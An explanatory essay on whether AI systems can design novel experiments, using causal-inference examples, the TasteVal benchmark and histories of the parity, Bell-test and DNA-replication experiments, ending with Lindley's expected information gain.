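# Can AI Systems Design Novel Experiments, and Why Is Experiment Design So Often the Hardest Step in Discovery?

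## What does it mean to design an experiment, and how does it differ from fitting data?

In an experiment, someone deliberately changes one thing and records what happens to another. Designing the experiment means deciding what to change, what to hold fixed, what to measure and how often, so that the result helps answer a question. Scientists have to make these decisions before they have any data to analyse. Computers have long been good at the analysis. It is much less clear whether AI systems can also design experiments, or come up with tests that no person had thought of, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as designing.

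Most AI in science is used after people have done the designing. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins after training on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that people give such a model the problem, the input and output formats, the training data and the measure of success.

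Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call fitting data the "easy problem" because everyone knows from the start what to optimise and how to score an answer, though they admit that it is quite hard. The hard problem is coming up with the problem. One of their cases is STAHLp, a program that worked out the role of oxygen after its makers gave it two statements about mercury and its oxide. Chemists of the 1770s had to work from many conflicting observations, and they did not routinely measure the air around a reaction. Lavoisier did, and fitting the older records of solids and liquids more closely would not have supplied the missing measurement.

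The pull towards existing data also appears in publication records. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million natural-science papers and found about 311,000 that used AI. Samples of the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of the other papers. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact explained almost none of the difference, but the availability of data appeared to be a major factor. This is a correlation, and most of the period studied predates today's systems, but it is consistent with researchers using AI where data already exist. Physics World quotes the researchers as wanting AI that also expands "sensory and experimental capacity".

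### A fertiliser trial

Suppose a gardener's question is whether a new fertiliser makes tomato plants bear more fruit. The hypothesis is a definite claim that could turn out false, such as that treated plants will yield at least a tenth more by weight. The gardener then designs the experiment, executes it over a summer of watering and weighing, and analyses the weights. The last step is revision, in which the gardener keeps, drops or changes the hypothesis, perhaps to "it helps only in poor soil", which starts another round.

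A gardener who chooses which plants get fertiliser is making an intervention, which means setting a variable deliberately instead of only observing its value. Asking neighbours who already use the fertiliser how their tomatoes did would be observation, and those neighbours may also water more, which would affect their tomatoes too. The plants that get no fertiliser are the control, which shows how the others would have grown without it.

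King uses the same kind of trial to explain confounding. If the treated plants grow in one type of soil and the untreated plants in another, nobody can tell the effect of the fertiliser from that of the soil. Soil is then a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the groups. The gardener can use one soil throughout, or put treated and untreated plants in every bed and toss a coin to decide which plants get fertiliser. The coin toss also protects against confounders the gardener has not thought of, at least on average.

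Noise is the random variation that remains, since no two plants yield exactly the same. Using more plants averages it out, but weighing one plant's crop ten times only shows how steady the scale is. A systematic error, such as a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams heavy, shifts every reading the same way, so repetition doesn't remove it. Whether it matters depends on the design. If both groups are weighed on the same scale, the 50 grams cancel in the comparison, but if each group has its own scale, the error may look like an effect of the fertiliser.

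A second instrument of a different type is a better safeguard against a false result than more readings from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* presents the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that different apparatus has different systematic errors, so it would be a strange coincidence if two unlike instruments produced the same false result.

The gardener might want other controls too. Some plants could get a fertiliser already known to work, to check that the trial can detect an effect at all. If the new product is a liquid, the untreated plants should get the same amount of plain water. Importantly for AI, King says that the right controls depend on what causes what, and that nobody can work them out from the statistical form of the data alone.

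### Three explanations for one set of data

A small numerical example shows why. Two quantities, X and Y, are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in a large set of recorded pairs they agree 80% of the time. So both are 1 in 40% of the pairs, both are 0 in another 40%, and each of the two possible mismatches makes up 10%.

X may cause Y, with a fair coin setting X and Y copying X with probability 0.8. Y may instead cause X, with the same probabilities. Or a hidden third factor may cause both. Suppose this factor is a fair coin, and X and Y each copy it independently with probability 0.887. X and Y agree when both copy it or both fail to, which happens with probability 0.887² + 0.113², or about 0.8.

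All three explanations predict the same table of records, so they fit equally well. A million more pairs would pin down the 80% more precisely and leave the choice exactly where it was. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables*, give the general reason. Any joint distribution of X and Y splits into factors in both directions,

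P(X) · P(Y given X) = P(Y) · P(X given Y),

and one can always choose a hidden cause that reproduces it as well.

An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by intervening. The first step is to set X to 1, regardless of what normally determines it, and observe Y. If X causes Y, then Y will be 1 in 80% of trials. Under the other two explanations, Y does not depend on X, so it will still be 1 in 50% of trials. The experimenter can then distinguish those two by setting Y to 1 and observing X.

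| Explanation | Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 50% | 80% |
| A third factor causes both | 50% | 50% |

The number of trials is also part of the design here. If the true rate is 50%, five trials still give four or more ones about 19% of the time, which is easy to mistake for a rate of 80%. With fifty trials, the explanations predict about 40 ones versus 25, and chance typically moves such counts by only about three.

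The example assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true, but X might cause Y while a hidden factor also affects both. Setting X to 1 might then give, say, 65% instead of the 80% in the passive records, and the hidden factor would account for the difference.

A cleverer analysis can sometimes replace the intervention, but only by relying on assumptions that the records can't confirm. Chalupka and colleagues built a classifier that guesses the causal direction from records alone. It assumes that the cause's distribution is independent of the mechanism linking cause to effect, and that all possible distributions and mechanisms are equally likely. On data that obeyed those assumptions, the classifier erred less than 0.1% of the time when each variable could take ten values, but about 40% of the time when each could take only two, where random guessing would err 50% of the time.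 For the symmetrical table above, their formula gives odds of exactly one to one. They also show that if some distributions or mechanisms are more likely than others, the classifier can be wrong every time.

Good design matters more as the number of variables grows. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, and that in the worst case this many are needed. The proof assumes that each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once and that there are no hidden causes or feedback loops. The formula gives two experiments for two variables and eleven for 1,024. An experimenter who could randomise only one variable at a time would need 1,023 experiments for those 1,024 variables.

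An intervention that could separate two explanations in principle may fail to do so in a given case. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) gives the extreme example, in which the variables turn out to be independent, a result compatible with every causal structure. A good fit can also leave open questions other than causal direction. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, describes curves that agree across a gap where nobody had measured, so the fit provides no information about what lies there.

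### From analysing records to running experiments

A program that receives only the recorded pairs cannot tell which of the three explanations is right. If the same program can control the switch that sets X, see the result and choose what to do next, it can find out which way the causation runs, even with no improvement in its ability to analyse data. This is the main difference in principle between AI that analyses data and AI that controls experiments.

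A program can draw causal conclusions from an archive if the archive includes the results of interventions, such as randomised drug trials. But those conclusions will mostly concern interventions that somebody else thought worth making.

King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first use of an AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Much of the recent work relies on language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, reason and write code in response to prompts. An agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, such as running tools or ordering experiments.

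Real experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often test such systems on a simulator, a program that computes the result an experiment would have if a given set of laws held. Scoring is simple because whoever wrote the simulator knows the right answer. But success on a simulator may not carry over to real experiments, because a simulation, as King puts it, establishes what follows from a model and its assumptions, and the model may still be wrong about the world.

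### Four levels of design

"Designing an experiment" covers tasks of very different kinds, and it helps to keep four levels apart.

At the level of choosing settings, the apparatus already exists and the designer picks values for its controls. One example is Mu2e, an experiment at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory that looks for a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) turning into an electron. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* describes AI managing the experiment's many fine-tuning controls.

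When someone has already listed the possible experiments, the task is to choose among them. A physicist who wants to know whether a new alloy is a superconductor, for example, might choose whether to measure its electrical resistance, magnetism or heat capacity first. A program can rank such a list by expected information gain, which is how much each experiment is predicted to reduce uncertainty on average. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, made this kind of choice among growth experiments of a single type.

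Arranging known parts in a new way gives the designer far more freedom. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) recounts how the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues failed to find an experiment that would produce a particular quantum state. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, which found one by combining standard laboratory components. Gragera Garcés's *Meta-design* (2026) reports that language models have since produced similar blueprints for quantum optics, including some for previously unknown constructions.

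Devising a new kind of test means finding an intervention or a measurement that no one had considered as an option. The cloud chamber is an example from physics. A charged particle leaves a visible trail of droplets in the chamber's supersaturated air, which let physicists see the path of a single particle. They could not have done this by adjusting the electroscopes of the day, which registered only the total effect of many particles.

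King makes a similar distinction. On this account, conventional design takes the intervention and the measurement as known and works out how to allocate, control and repeat them. Experiment selection takes a list or range of settings as given. Inventing an experiment starts with only a hypothesis, background knowledge, some materials and a description of what the laboratory can do, and must produce a valid procedure whose possible outcomes distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. King finds that relatively little research has tackled this directly, and that existing AI scientists (systems meant to propose hypotheses, design tests and interpret the results) usually choose their actions from a small set that people defined.

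The key concept here is the design space, the set of experiments that a person or program can consider. A program that adjusts settings, picks from a menu or rearranges optical parts searches a space that someone else defined, even if that space is enormous. A new kind of test enlarges the space. The distinction between searching a space and enlarging it is not sharp, though. A cloud chamber is also made of known parts, and Charles Wilson built the first ones to study clouds. The new idea was to treat condensation as a record of a particle's path.

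### New to whom?

The word "novel" causes similar problems. An experiment can be new to the system, meaning that the program produced it without having encountered it before, even if it is already in textbooks. This is hard to establish for a language model trained on a large share of published science, so King wants novelty judged on unsolved problems, where the training data can't contain the answer.

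An experiment can be new to the literature, meaning nobody has published it, or new in kind, meaning it uses an intervention or a way of measuring that has no precedent. The first is a weak standard on its own, because a familiar measurement on a slightly different sample will often meet it. Neither kind of novelty makes an experiment informative, since even an unprecedented test may fail to distinguish between the hypotheses researchers care about.

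*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that turns these distinctions into grades for machine-learning experiments. Language models design experiments to improve a score on a fixed research problem, and a separate agent writes the code. A submission was "Tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "Composed" if it combined published components in a way not found in the literature, "Modified" if it changed the structure of a component, and "Invented" if at least one structural component had no precedent in the literature. A language model with web access assigned the grades. None of the 540 submissions by 18 models was Invented, and neither were any by the human experts who attempted the same problems. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

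## Why is designing the experiment so often the hardest step?

Designing experiments is hard for people as well as machines. It is arguably the hardest step in discovery because an experiment has to meet several conditions at once, and failing any one of them can make the result useless.

### What a design has to get right

Theories often concern things that nobody can observe directly, such as how a molecule copies itself. To test such a theory, someone must find a measurable quantity that would come out differently if the theory were false or a rival were true. Otherwise the result can fit the theory perfectly and still give no reason to prefer it over its rivals, just as the recorded pairs of X and Y fitted three causal explanations equally well.

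Even a clear difference between predictions depends on further assumptions. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, samples and surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the failure does not show which.

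The search for the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, is a standard example of Duhem's problem. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling along two perpendicular paths, expecting the Earth's motion through the ether to delay one beam. They detected no difference. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by assuming that moving objects shorten in their direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. Experiment designers can't escape this problem, but they can reduce it by checking the assumptions separately or by finding a test that needs fewer of them.

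Experiment design faces practical obstacles as well as logical ones. Other processes may imitate the signal or mask it. The necessary instrument may not exist, as was the case with gravitational waves for decades before physicists built the LIGO detectors. A flaw in the design may also go unnoticed until the money and time have been spent.

Franklin (2005), in *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, describes a mistake of this last kind that lasted about a decade. The theorist Nevill Mott had calculated that electrons scattered twice from heavy nuclei should show a difference between the forward and backward directions. Most experimenters in the 1930s couldn't find it, and one declared the theory untenable. They had all bounced their electrons off the front of a metal foil to limit the background from electrons that scatter many times. But this let in electrons that had reached the counter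 through a few smaller deflections, which hid the effect. It appeared once experimenters sent the electrons through the foil instead. Researchers can usually correct a mistake in analysis using the same data, but these physicists needed new apparatus.

### Parity: the test that nobody had done

Parity conservation is the principle that the mirror image of a physical process obeys the same laws as the process. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, explains it with the puzzle of how to tell a being in a distant galaxy which way is right. Doing so would require an experiment whose outcome differs between left and right, and physicists knew of none until 1957. They had treated parity conservation as a general law since the 1920s.

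By the mid-1950s, physicists had found two particles that were hard to reconcile with the law. The tau and the theta had the same mass and lifetime, but the tau decayed into three pions and the theta into two. Those end products have opposite parity, so the tau and theta could be a single particle only if its decay violated parity. The weak interaction, the force responsible for this decay, also causes beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron.

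In spring 1956 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the evidence for parity conservation. According to San José State University, they spent two weeks on a compilation of nearly a thousand pages. They found good evidence that parity is conserved in the strong and electromagnetic interactions, but no evidence either way in the weak interaction, despite many beta-decay measurements.

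Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, explained why those measurements could not show whether the weak interaction conserves parity. They considered an interaction with one part that conserves parity, with strength C, and another that does not, with strength C′. The quantities that experimenters had been measuring, such as the energy spectrum of the electrons, depend only on terms in |C|² and |C′|², so the same data could come from a mirror-symmetric interaction or from a mixture of the two parts. The product CC′, which would reveal a mixture, appears only when multiplied by a quantity that changes sign in a mirror, and nobody had measured such a quantity.

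The component of an electron's momentum along the spin of its parent nucleus is such a quantity. Lee and Yang proposed lining up the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei and counting the electrons that emerge at each angle θ from the spin. The intensity in a given direction is proportional to

1 + α cos θ,

where α is proportional to CC′. If parity holds, α is zero and equal numbers of electrons emerge along the spin and against it.

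They also rejected some tests that look just as good. One such test would count the gamma rays that the same nuclei emit. Gamma emission is electromagnetic and conserves parity, so the count would be symmetrical whatever happened in the beta decay. The gamma rays' circular polarisation could reveal a violation, but the usual detectors could not register it.

The choice of cobalt owed much to Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on beta decay at Columbia University. When Lee asked her about existing evidence, others had suggested getting polarised nuclei (nuclei with aligned spins) from nuclear reactions or a beam of reactor neutrons. Wu distrusted both ideas and recommended cobalt-60 cooled by adiabatic demagnetisation. In this method, experimenters magnetise a salt, remove the heat this produces, and then switch off the field, which cools the salt to a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero.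 At that temperature, heat no longer disrupts the alignment of the nuclear spins.

The main idea took one conversation, but getting it to work took the rest of the year. Wu, in *The Parity Violation in Weak Interactions*, names two techniques that nobody had tried: running an electron detector inside the cryostat (the refrigerated vessel), and keeping a thin surface layer of cobalt polarised for long enough to collect data. The electrons could escape only from a thin layer at the surface, which was also where stray heat arrived.

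On 4 June 1956 Wu telephoned Ernest Ambler, a low-temperature physicist at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, and then spent two months testing detectors. According to NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*, about midway through the preparations the team rebuilt its stainless-steel apparatus in glass because the original kept releasing gas into the vacuum. When they cooled the first thin source, its polarisation disappeared within seconds.

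To fix this, the team surrounded the source with a housing of cold crystals. Wu and two helpers grew about ten large crystals in three weeks and hollowed them out with a dentist's drill. With the housing in place, the counting rate changed unmistakably when the field came on. But it never changed back, even after the source had warmed up. The field had twisted the crystals, the glue had failed in the cold, and the housing had collapsed. The team tied the next housing together with nylon thread and saw a genuine effect in mid-December by Wu's account, or just after Christmas according to NIST's *The Fall of Parity*.

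Duhem's problem arose here because magnetism in the crystals might have bent the electrons' paths and produced the same uneven count. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) describes two checks. The team dried a drop of cobalt solution on a plastic disc and fixed it inside the same housing, where the cobalt stayed too warm to polarise, and the large asymmetry did not appear. They also used gamma-ray counters to follow the polarisation of the real source as it warmed over about six minutes, and the asymmetry disappeared at the same time as the polarisation. More electrons had emerged against the spin than along it. The difference was about 25% in the raw counts and close to the largest possible value after Wu's corrections.

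The team finished its checks on 9 January 1957. By then another Columbia group, which had heard the early news, had found the same violation in the decay of muons. Lee and Yang had suggested that test too. The group used an existing cyclotron beam and, according to NIST, designed and ran the experiment within a day or two. The contrast suggests that Wu spent most of her half-year making an instrument capable of the test, and much less of it on the test's principle.

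### Bell's theorem: five years to a usable prediction

In 1935 Albert Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. The theory predicts strong correlations between measurements on two distant "entangled" particles, and the three physicists thought each particle must carry predetermined properties that determine its results. Local realism is the view that such properties exist and that no influence travels faster than light. For almost three decades the dispute seemed to be only about interpretation, because neither side doubted the predictions.

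In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that local realism limits how strong the correlations between separated particles can be, and that quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit. The difference was measurable in principle. But John Clauser recalls in *Early History of Bell's Theorem Theory and Experiment* that Bell's result held for ideal equipment, and that he, then a graduate student, had to derive a version that real equipment could test. Clauser (2024) says that Bell's paper contained no testable prediction. Clauser was a participant, and Aspect, in *Closing the Door on Einstein and Bohr's Quantum Debate*, gives Bell more of the credit. Still, Clauser's search for data shows how far the theorem was from an experiment.

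Two published experiments looked relevant. Wu and Irving Shaknov had measured pairs of gamma rays, and Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins had measured pairs of photons from calcium atoms. When Clauser gave a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kocher was in the room and said that he and Commins had done their experiment to test this. Clauser checked in the library and found that they had set their polarisers only at 0 and 90 degrees to each other, the same two angles Wu and Shaknov had used.

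At those angles the two theories agree. Suppose each photon scores +1 if it passes its polariser and −1 if it doesn't, and the product of the two scores is averaged over many pairs. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of cos 2φ when the polarisers are φ apart, which is 1 at 0 degrees and −1 at 90. A simple local model, in which both photons share a hidden direction and each passes any polariser within 45 degrees of it, gives the same two values. At 22.5 degrees, though, the model gives 0.5, while quantum mechanics gives 0.71. *Proposed Experiment to Test Local Hidden-Variable Theories* (Clauser, 1969) pointed out that the calcium experiment could have been a test if it had used angles in between.

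Abner Shimony and Michael Horne had reached the same conclusion independently, and Richard Holt was preparing an experiment at Harvard. The four joined forces and in 1969 published an inequality that covers every local realist theory. Suppose each particle can face either of two settings. Under local realism it carries a definite answer, +1 or −1, for both: x₀ and x₁ for one particle, y₀ and y₁ for the other. Then

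x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

One of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the expression is 2 or −2 for every pair. Its average over many pairs, called S, cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts up to 2√2, or about 2.83, at well-chosen angles. As Clauser and Shimony (1978) acknowledge, the 1969 paper also added an assumption about detection so that experimenters could run the test with existing technology.

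Freedman and Clauser (1972), in *Experimental Test of Local Hidden-Variable Theories*, carried it out with calcium atoms and polarisers made from stacks of glass sheets. Each counter caught less than 0.2% of the photons, so even with the polarisers removed they recorded at most about one pair every three seconds. They collected data for about 200 hours. Under local realism, their form of the inequality limited the difference between the coincidence rates at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, each divided by the rate without polarisers, to at most 0.25. They measured a difference of 0.300 ± 0.008.

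The Harvard experiment's results disagreed with quantum mechanics at first. Clauser repeated the experiment and in 1976 published a result that agreed with the theory. The Harvard physicists eventually attributed their anomaly to a systematic error.

An advocate of local realism could still explain the results in two ways. The polarisers were fixed while the photons were in flight, so one side might somehow have influenced the other (the locality loophole). And the few photons detected might not have been typical of the rest (the detection loophole). In 1982 Alain Aspect and colleagues switched the settings during the flight, though not fully at random, and in 1998 a group in Innsbruck used true random choices. To close the detection loophole with photons, experimenters had to detect a photon's partner more than two-thirds of the time. Aspect notes that no single-photon technology could do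 this until shortly before 2013. Two groups managed it that year, but without closing the locality loophole.

In 2015, three groups each closed both loopholes in a single experiment. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) describes entangling electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart at Delft. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. In that time, each side had to choose a random setting and prepare the measurement, which took up to 0.48 microseconds, and then read out the electron, which took 3.7 microseconds. That left 0.09 microseconds. A third laboratory signalled when a pair was ready, and every signalled trial counted, so the detectors did not select which trials were included. Bell had proposed this scheme. Physics Today's *Three groups close the loopholes in tests of Bell's theorem*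 reports that the Delft team had entangled diamonds only three metres apart in 2013 and had to move the equipment into separate laboratories.

Only about six in a billion attempts at Delft produced an entangled pair. In 220 hours the team ran 245 trials and found S = 2.42, with a probability of 0.039 that a local realist theory would do as well by chance. That result is about two standard deviations, against six in 1972, but the Delft experiment is the better test because it relies on fewer assumptions. More hours on the 1972 apparatus would have narrowed the uncertainty but left both loopholes open. The groups in Vienna and Boulder used photons and closed the loopholes with far stronger statistics. Aspect concedes that even these tests assume, for instance, that no event in the distant past fixed both the "random" settings and the particles' properties.

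### DNA: telling old material from new

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is a double helix and suggested that it might replicate by separating its two strands and using each as the template for a new partner. Max Delbrück doubted that such long strands could untwist. He proposed instead that they break and rejoin during copying, which would scatter old pieces through both copies. A third possibility was that the original helix stays whole and an entirely new one forms beside it.

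All three mechanisms turn one DNA molecule into two identical ones, so analysing the sequence or composition of the copies could not show which mechanism had made them. Testing the mechanisms required a way to tell old atoms from new. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl, who met in 1954, first planned to mark DNA with a heavy substitute for one of its bases, using viruses that infect bacteria. They later switched to bacteria and to nitrogen-15, a heavier form of nitrogen that bacteria build into their DNA.

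This label makes DNA less than 1% denser, and no standard method could separate molecules so similar, so they developed one with the chemist Jerome Vinograd. They spun a solution of caesium chloride and DNA in an ultracentrifuge until the solution was denser towards the bottom of the cell. The DNA then collected in a narrow band where the solution matched its density.

Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria in nitrogen-15 for 14 generations, switched them abruptly to ordinary nitrogen, and took samples as they multiplied. The mechanisms predict different bands:

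| How DNA copies itself | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| The strands separate | All half-heavy | Half half-heavy, half light |
| The original stays whole | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Old pieces scatter | All half-heavy | All one-quarter heavy |

The timing of the samples was essential to the design. A sample after one generation rules out the mechanism in which the original DNA stays intact, but it cannot distinguish between the other two, so stopping there would not have answered Delbrück's objection. Meselson and Stahl found one half-heavy band after the first generation and two equal bands, half-heavy and light, after the second, as Watson and Crick's mechanism requires. They published the result in 1958 in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*.

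From 1953, most of the time spent on the Meselson–Stahl experiment went into finding the label, the organism and the method of separation. Each centrifuge run took about 20 hours, and anyone who knew what each model of DNA replication predicted could read the photographs. The experiment also had a Duhem problem, because it showed that DNA consists of two parts that survive copying, but identifying those parts as single strands required a further assumption. The biochemist Liebe Cavalieri argued for some years that each part was a complete double helix and that two of them lay side by side.

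### When another step was harder

These cases favour the claim, but it is easy to find others that don't. In general relativity, the decisive measurement came long before the theory, and nobody had to design an experiment to get it. By 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had shown that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's laws predict, and later work put the excess at about 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein had his first idea for a new theory of gravity in 1907 but did not find equations that gave this number until November 1915.

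A test designed too early could even have misled people. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far the Sun's gravity should bend starlight and got half the value that his finished theory predicts. Bad weather in 1912 and war in 1914 stopped expeditions that might have checked the 1911 figure during solar eclipses.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of artificial general intelligence based on this episode. *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the test as training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. This would test theory formation. The training data would include Mercury's anomaly and Einstein's early papers on gravity, and the system could succeed without proposing any measurements. A comparable test of experiment design might stop the training data at the start of 1956 and ask the system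 how to find out whether the weak interaction conserves parity.

With quasicrystals, the hard part was getting people to accept the result. On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, a materials scientist visiting the National Bureau of Standards, examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an ordinary electron microscope. The diffraction pattern had tenfold symmetry, which crystallographers at the time thought impossible because no repeating arrangement of atoms can produce it. The measurement was routine, but Shechtman's group leader asked him to leave the group, the first paper didn't appear until late 1984, and the chemist Linus Pauling, a double Nobel laureate, attacked the finding for years. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992.

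Franklin reports that parity violation had sceptics too, including Richard Feynman, who bet against it, and Wolfgang Pauli, who was ready to wager a large sum. Yet almost everyone accepted it within weeks of the results. The designs may explain much of the difference, because three parity experiments on two different processes agreed and Wu's team had ruled out the obvious artefacts in advance. If so, designing an experiment includes some of the work of persuading people.

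The most serious rival for the hardest step is choosing the problem, which Battleday and Gershman call the "hard problem". They divide it into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding what constraints it must satisfy. Scientists seldom settle either permanently, because work on a problem often shows that it was the wrong one. In one of their examples, biologists had wanted to know how a chain of amino acids folds, step by step, but the developers of AlphaFold 2 tried to predict only the final shape. This let them use large archives of protein sequences that reveal little about the folding process.

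The history of parity violation supports their view better than any of their own cases, because a workable experiment existed before physicists were asking whether parity is violated. Franklin describes how Richard Cox and colleagues, and then Cox's student Carl Chase, scattered electrons from radioactive sources nearly thirty years before Wu's experiment. They found a difference between left and right that, in retrospect, was evidence of parity violation. The published effect has the wrong sign, probably because Cox mixed up the coordinates when writing it up. Nobody at the time, including Cox and Chase, connected the result with parity, and other physicists were busy looking for Mott's effect.

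However, the question and the design are hard to separate here. Once Lee and Yang asked whether weak interactions distinguish left from right, they could tell from the mathematics what kind of quantity to measure. A clear question does not always lead so directly to an experiment. With Bell's theorem, the question was clear in 1964, but a feasible test took another five years to formulate. Work on DNA replication followed a similar course.

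### Hardest in what sense?

People who call a step the hardest may mean that it takes the longest, costs the most, fails most often or needs the rarest skill. These measures can disagree even within one discovery. On elapsed time alone, the five cases come out as follows:

| Discovery | Slowest stage | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| Parity violation | Noticing that nobody had tested the law | 30 years |
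| Violation of Bell's inequality | Removing the extra assumptions from the test | 43 years (1972–2015) |
| DNA replication | Finding a workable test | 4 years (1953–1957) |
| General relativity | Completing the theory | 8 years (1907–1915) |
| Quasicrystals | Gaining acceptance | 10 years (1982–1992) |

Design was the slowest step for DNA, and also for Bell's inequality if the wait for better detectors counts as design. If that wait counts as engineering instead, the design time is much shorter. Elapsed time also includes years when hardly anyone was working on the problem. Clauser remembers testing quantum mechanics as unfashionable, and he did the 1972 experiment with half his time in a post meant for radio astronomy.

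The time, people and equipment required are clearer evidence that the experiment was the harder step. Lee and Yang did their survey in two weeks with a borrowed book. The cobalt test occupied five physicists and several helpers for half a year, at one of the two or three American laboratories equipped for it. Much of this work was construction, but construction overlapped with design. The crystal housing, the glass apparatus and the nylon thread were all design changes the team made after something had failed.

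Failure rates are harder to judge, because failed designs often go unpublished. The long series of misleading electron-scattering experiments in the 1930s is on record only because so many physicists cared about Mott's prediction.

The cases are mixed on whether skill at designing experiments is rare. Bell, David Bohm and Louis de Broglie all told Clauser that they knew of no experiment that tested Bell's theorem. But Clauser and Shimony's group then arrived at the same design independently, so perhaps interest in testing the theorem was rarer than the skill to design the test.

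This evidence doesn't show how often design is the hardest step. Battleday and Gershman argue from three selected case studies, and parity, Bell's theorem and DNA replication are famous partly because their experiments were ingenious. A proper measurement would take a sample of discoveries chosen without regard to which step was hardest, and record the time, money and failed attempts that went into each step. The histories support the weaker claim that design can delay a discovery for years after the question is clear, when better analysis of the existing data would not have helped.

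These examples also show that the difficulty arises at different levels of design. Lee and Yang chose from a list of beta-decay measurements, although they had to write the list themselves. Wu's team combined existing techniques, since physicists could already align cobalt nuclei and count electrons but had not done both inside one cryostat. Density-gradient centrifugation comes closest to a new kind of test. The test of local realism needed only a change of settings, from angles of 0 and 90 degrees to 22.5 and 67.5. A program given both theories and a range of possible angles could have worked out before the experiment that the original angles could not test local realism.

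## How can a machine calculate which experiment would be most informative?

To reject the angles of 0 and 90 degrees, a program would have needed a measure of how much experimenters could learn from each choice of angles. The British statistician Dennis Lindley had published such a measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), eight years before Bell's theorem. Statisticians now call it expected information gain, and many programs that choose experiments use or approximate it.

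### Lindley's measure

The measure is built on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. If the hypotheses under consideration have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Two equally likely hypotheses have 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. If the probability of one rises to 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is 0 bits.

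Nobody knows an experiment's result in advance, but each hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible result. A program can therefore suppose each result in turn, update the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, and work out how much entropy would be left. Lindley's measure weights these remaining entropies by how likely each result is, and subtracts their average from the current entropy:

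expected information gain = H(hypotheses now) − average H(hypotheses after the result).

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Test A comes out positive with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the overall chance of a positive result is 0.7. A positive result would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.45/0.7, or 64%, leaving 0.940 bits of uncertainty. A negative result has a chance of 0.3 and would lower that probability to 0.05/0.3, or 17%, leaving 0.650 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650 = 0.853 bits, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.853 = 0.147 bits.

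Test B is positive with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. Either result leaves one hypothesis at 90% probability, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Test C is positive half the time under both hypotheses, so neither result changes their probabilities and the gain is zero.

| Test | Positive under first hypothesis | Positive under second hypothesis | Expected gain (bits) |
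|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.147 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Test C shows that an unpredictable result can be worthless. Before the test, nothing could be less predictable than C's result, which is a coin toss. B's result is also a coin toss beforehand, but someone who knew the true hypothesis could predict it 90% of the time, while the same knowledge would be no help with C. This suggests a second way to write the formula, which always gives the same answer:

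expected information gain = H(result) − average H(result once the true hypothesis is known).

The first term is the total unpredictability of the result, and the second is the part that comes from noise. The difference is 1 − 0.469 for B and 1 − 1 for C.

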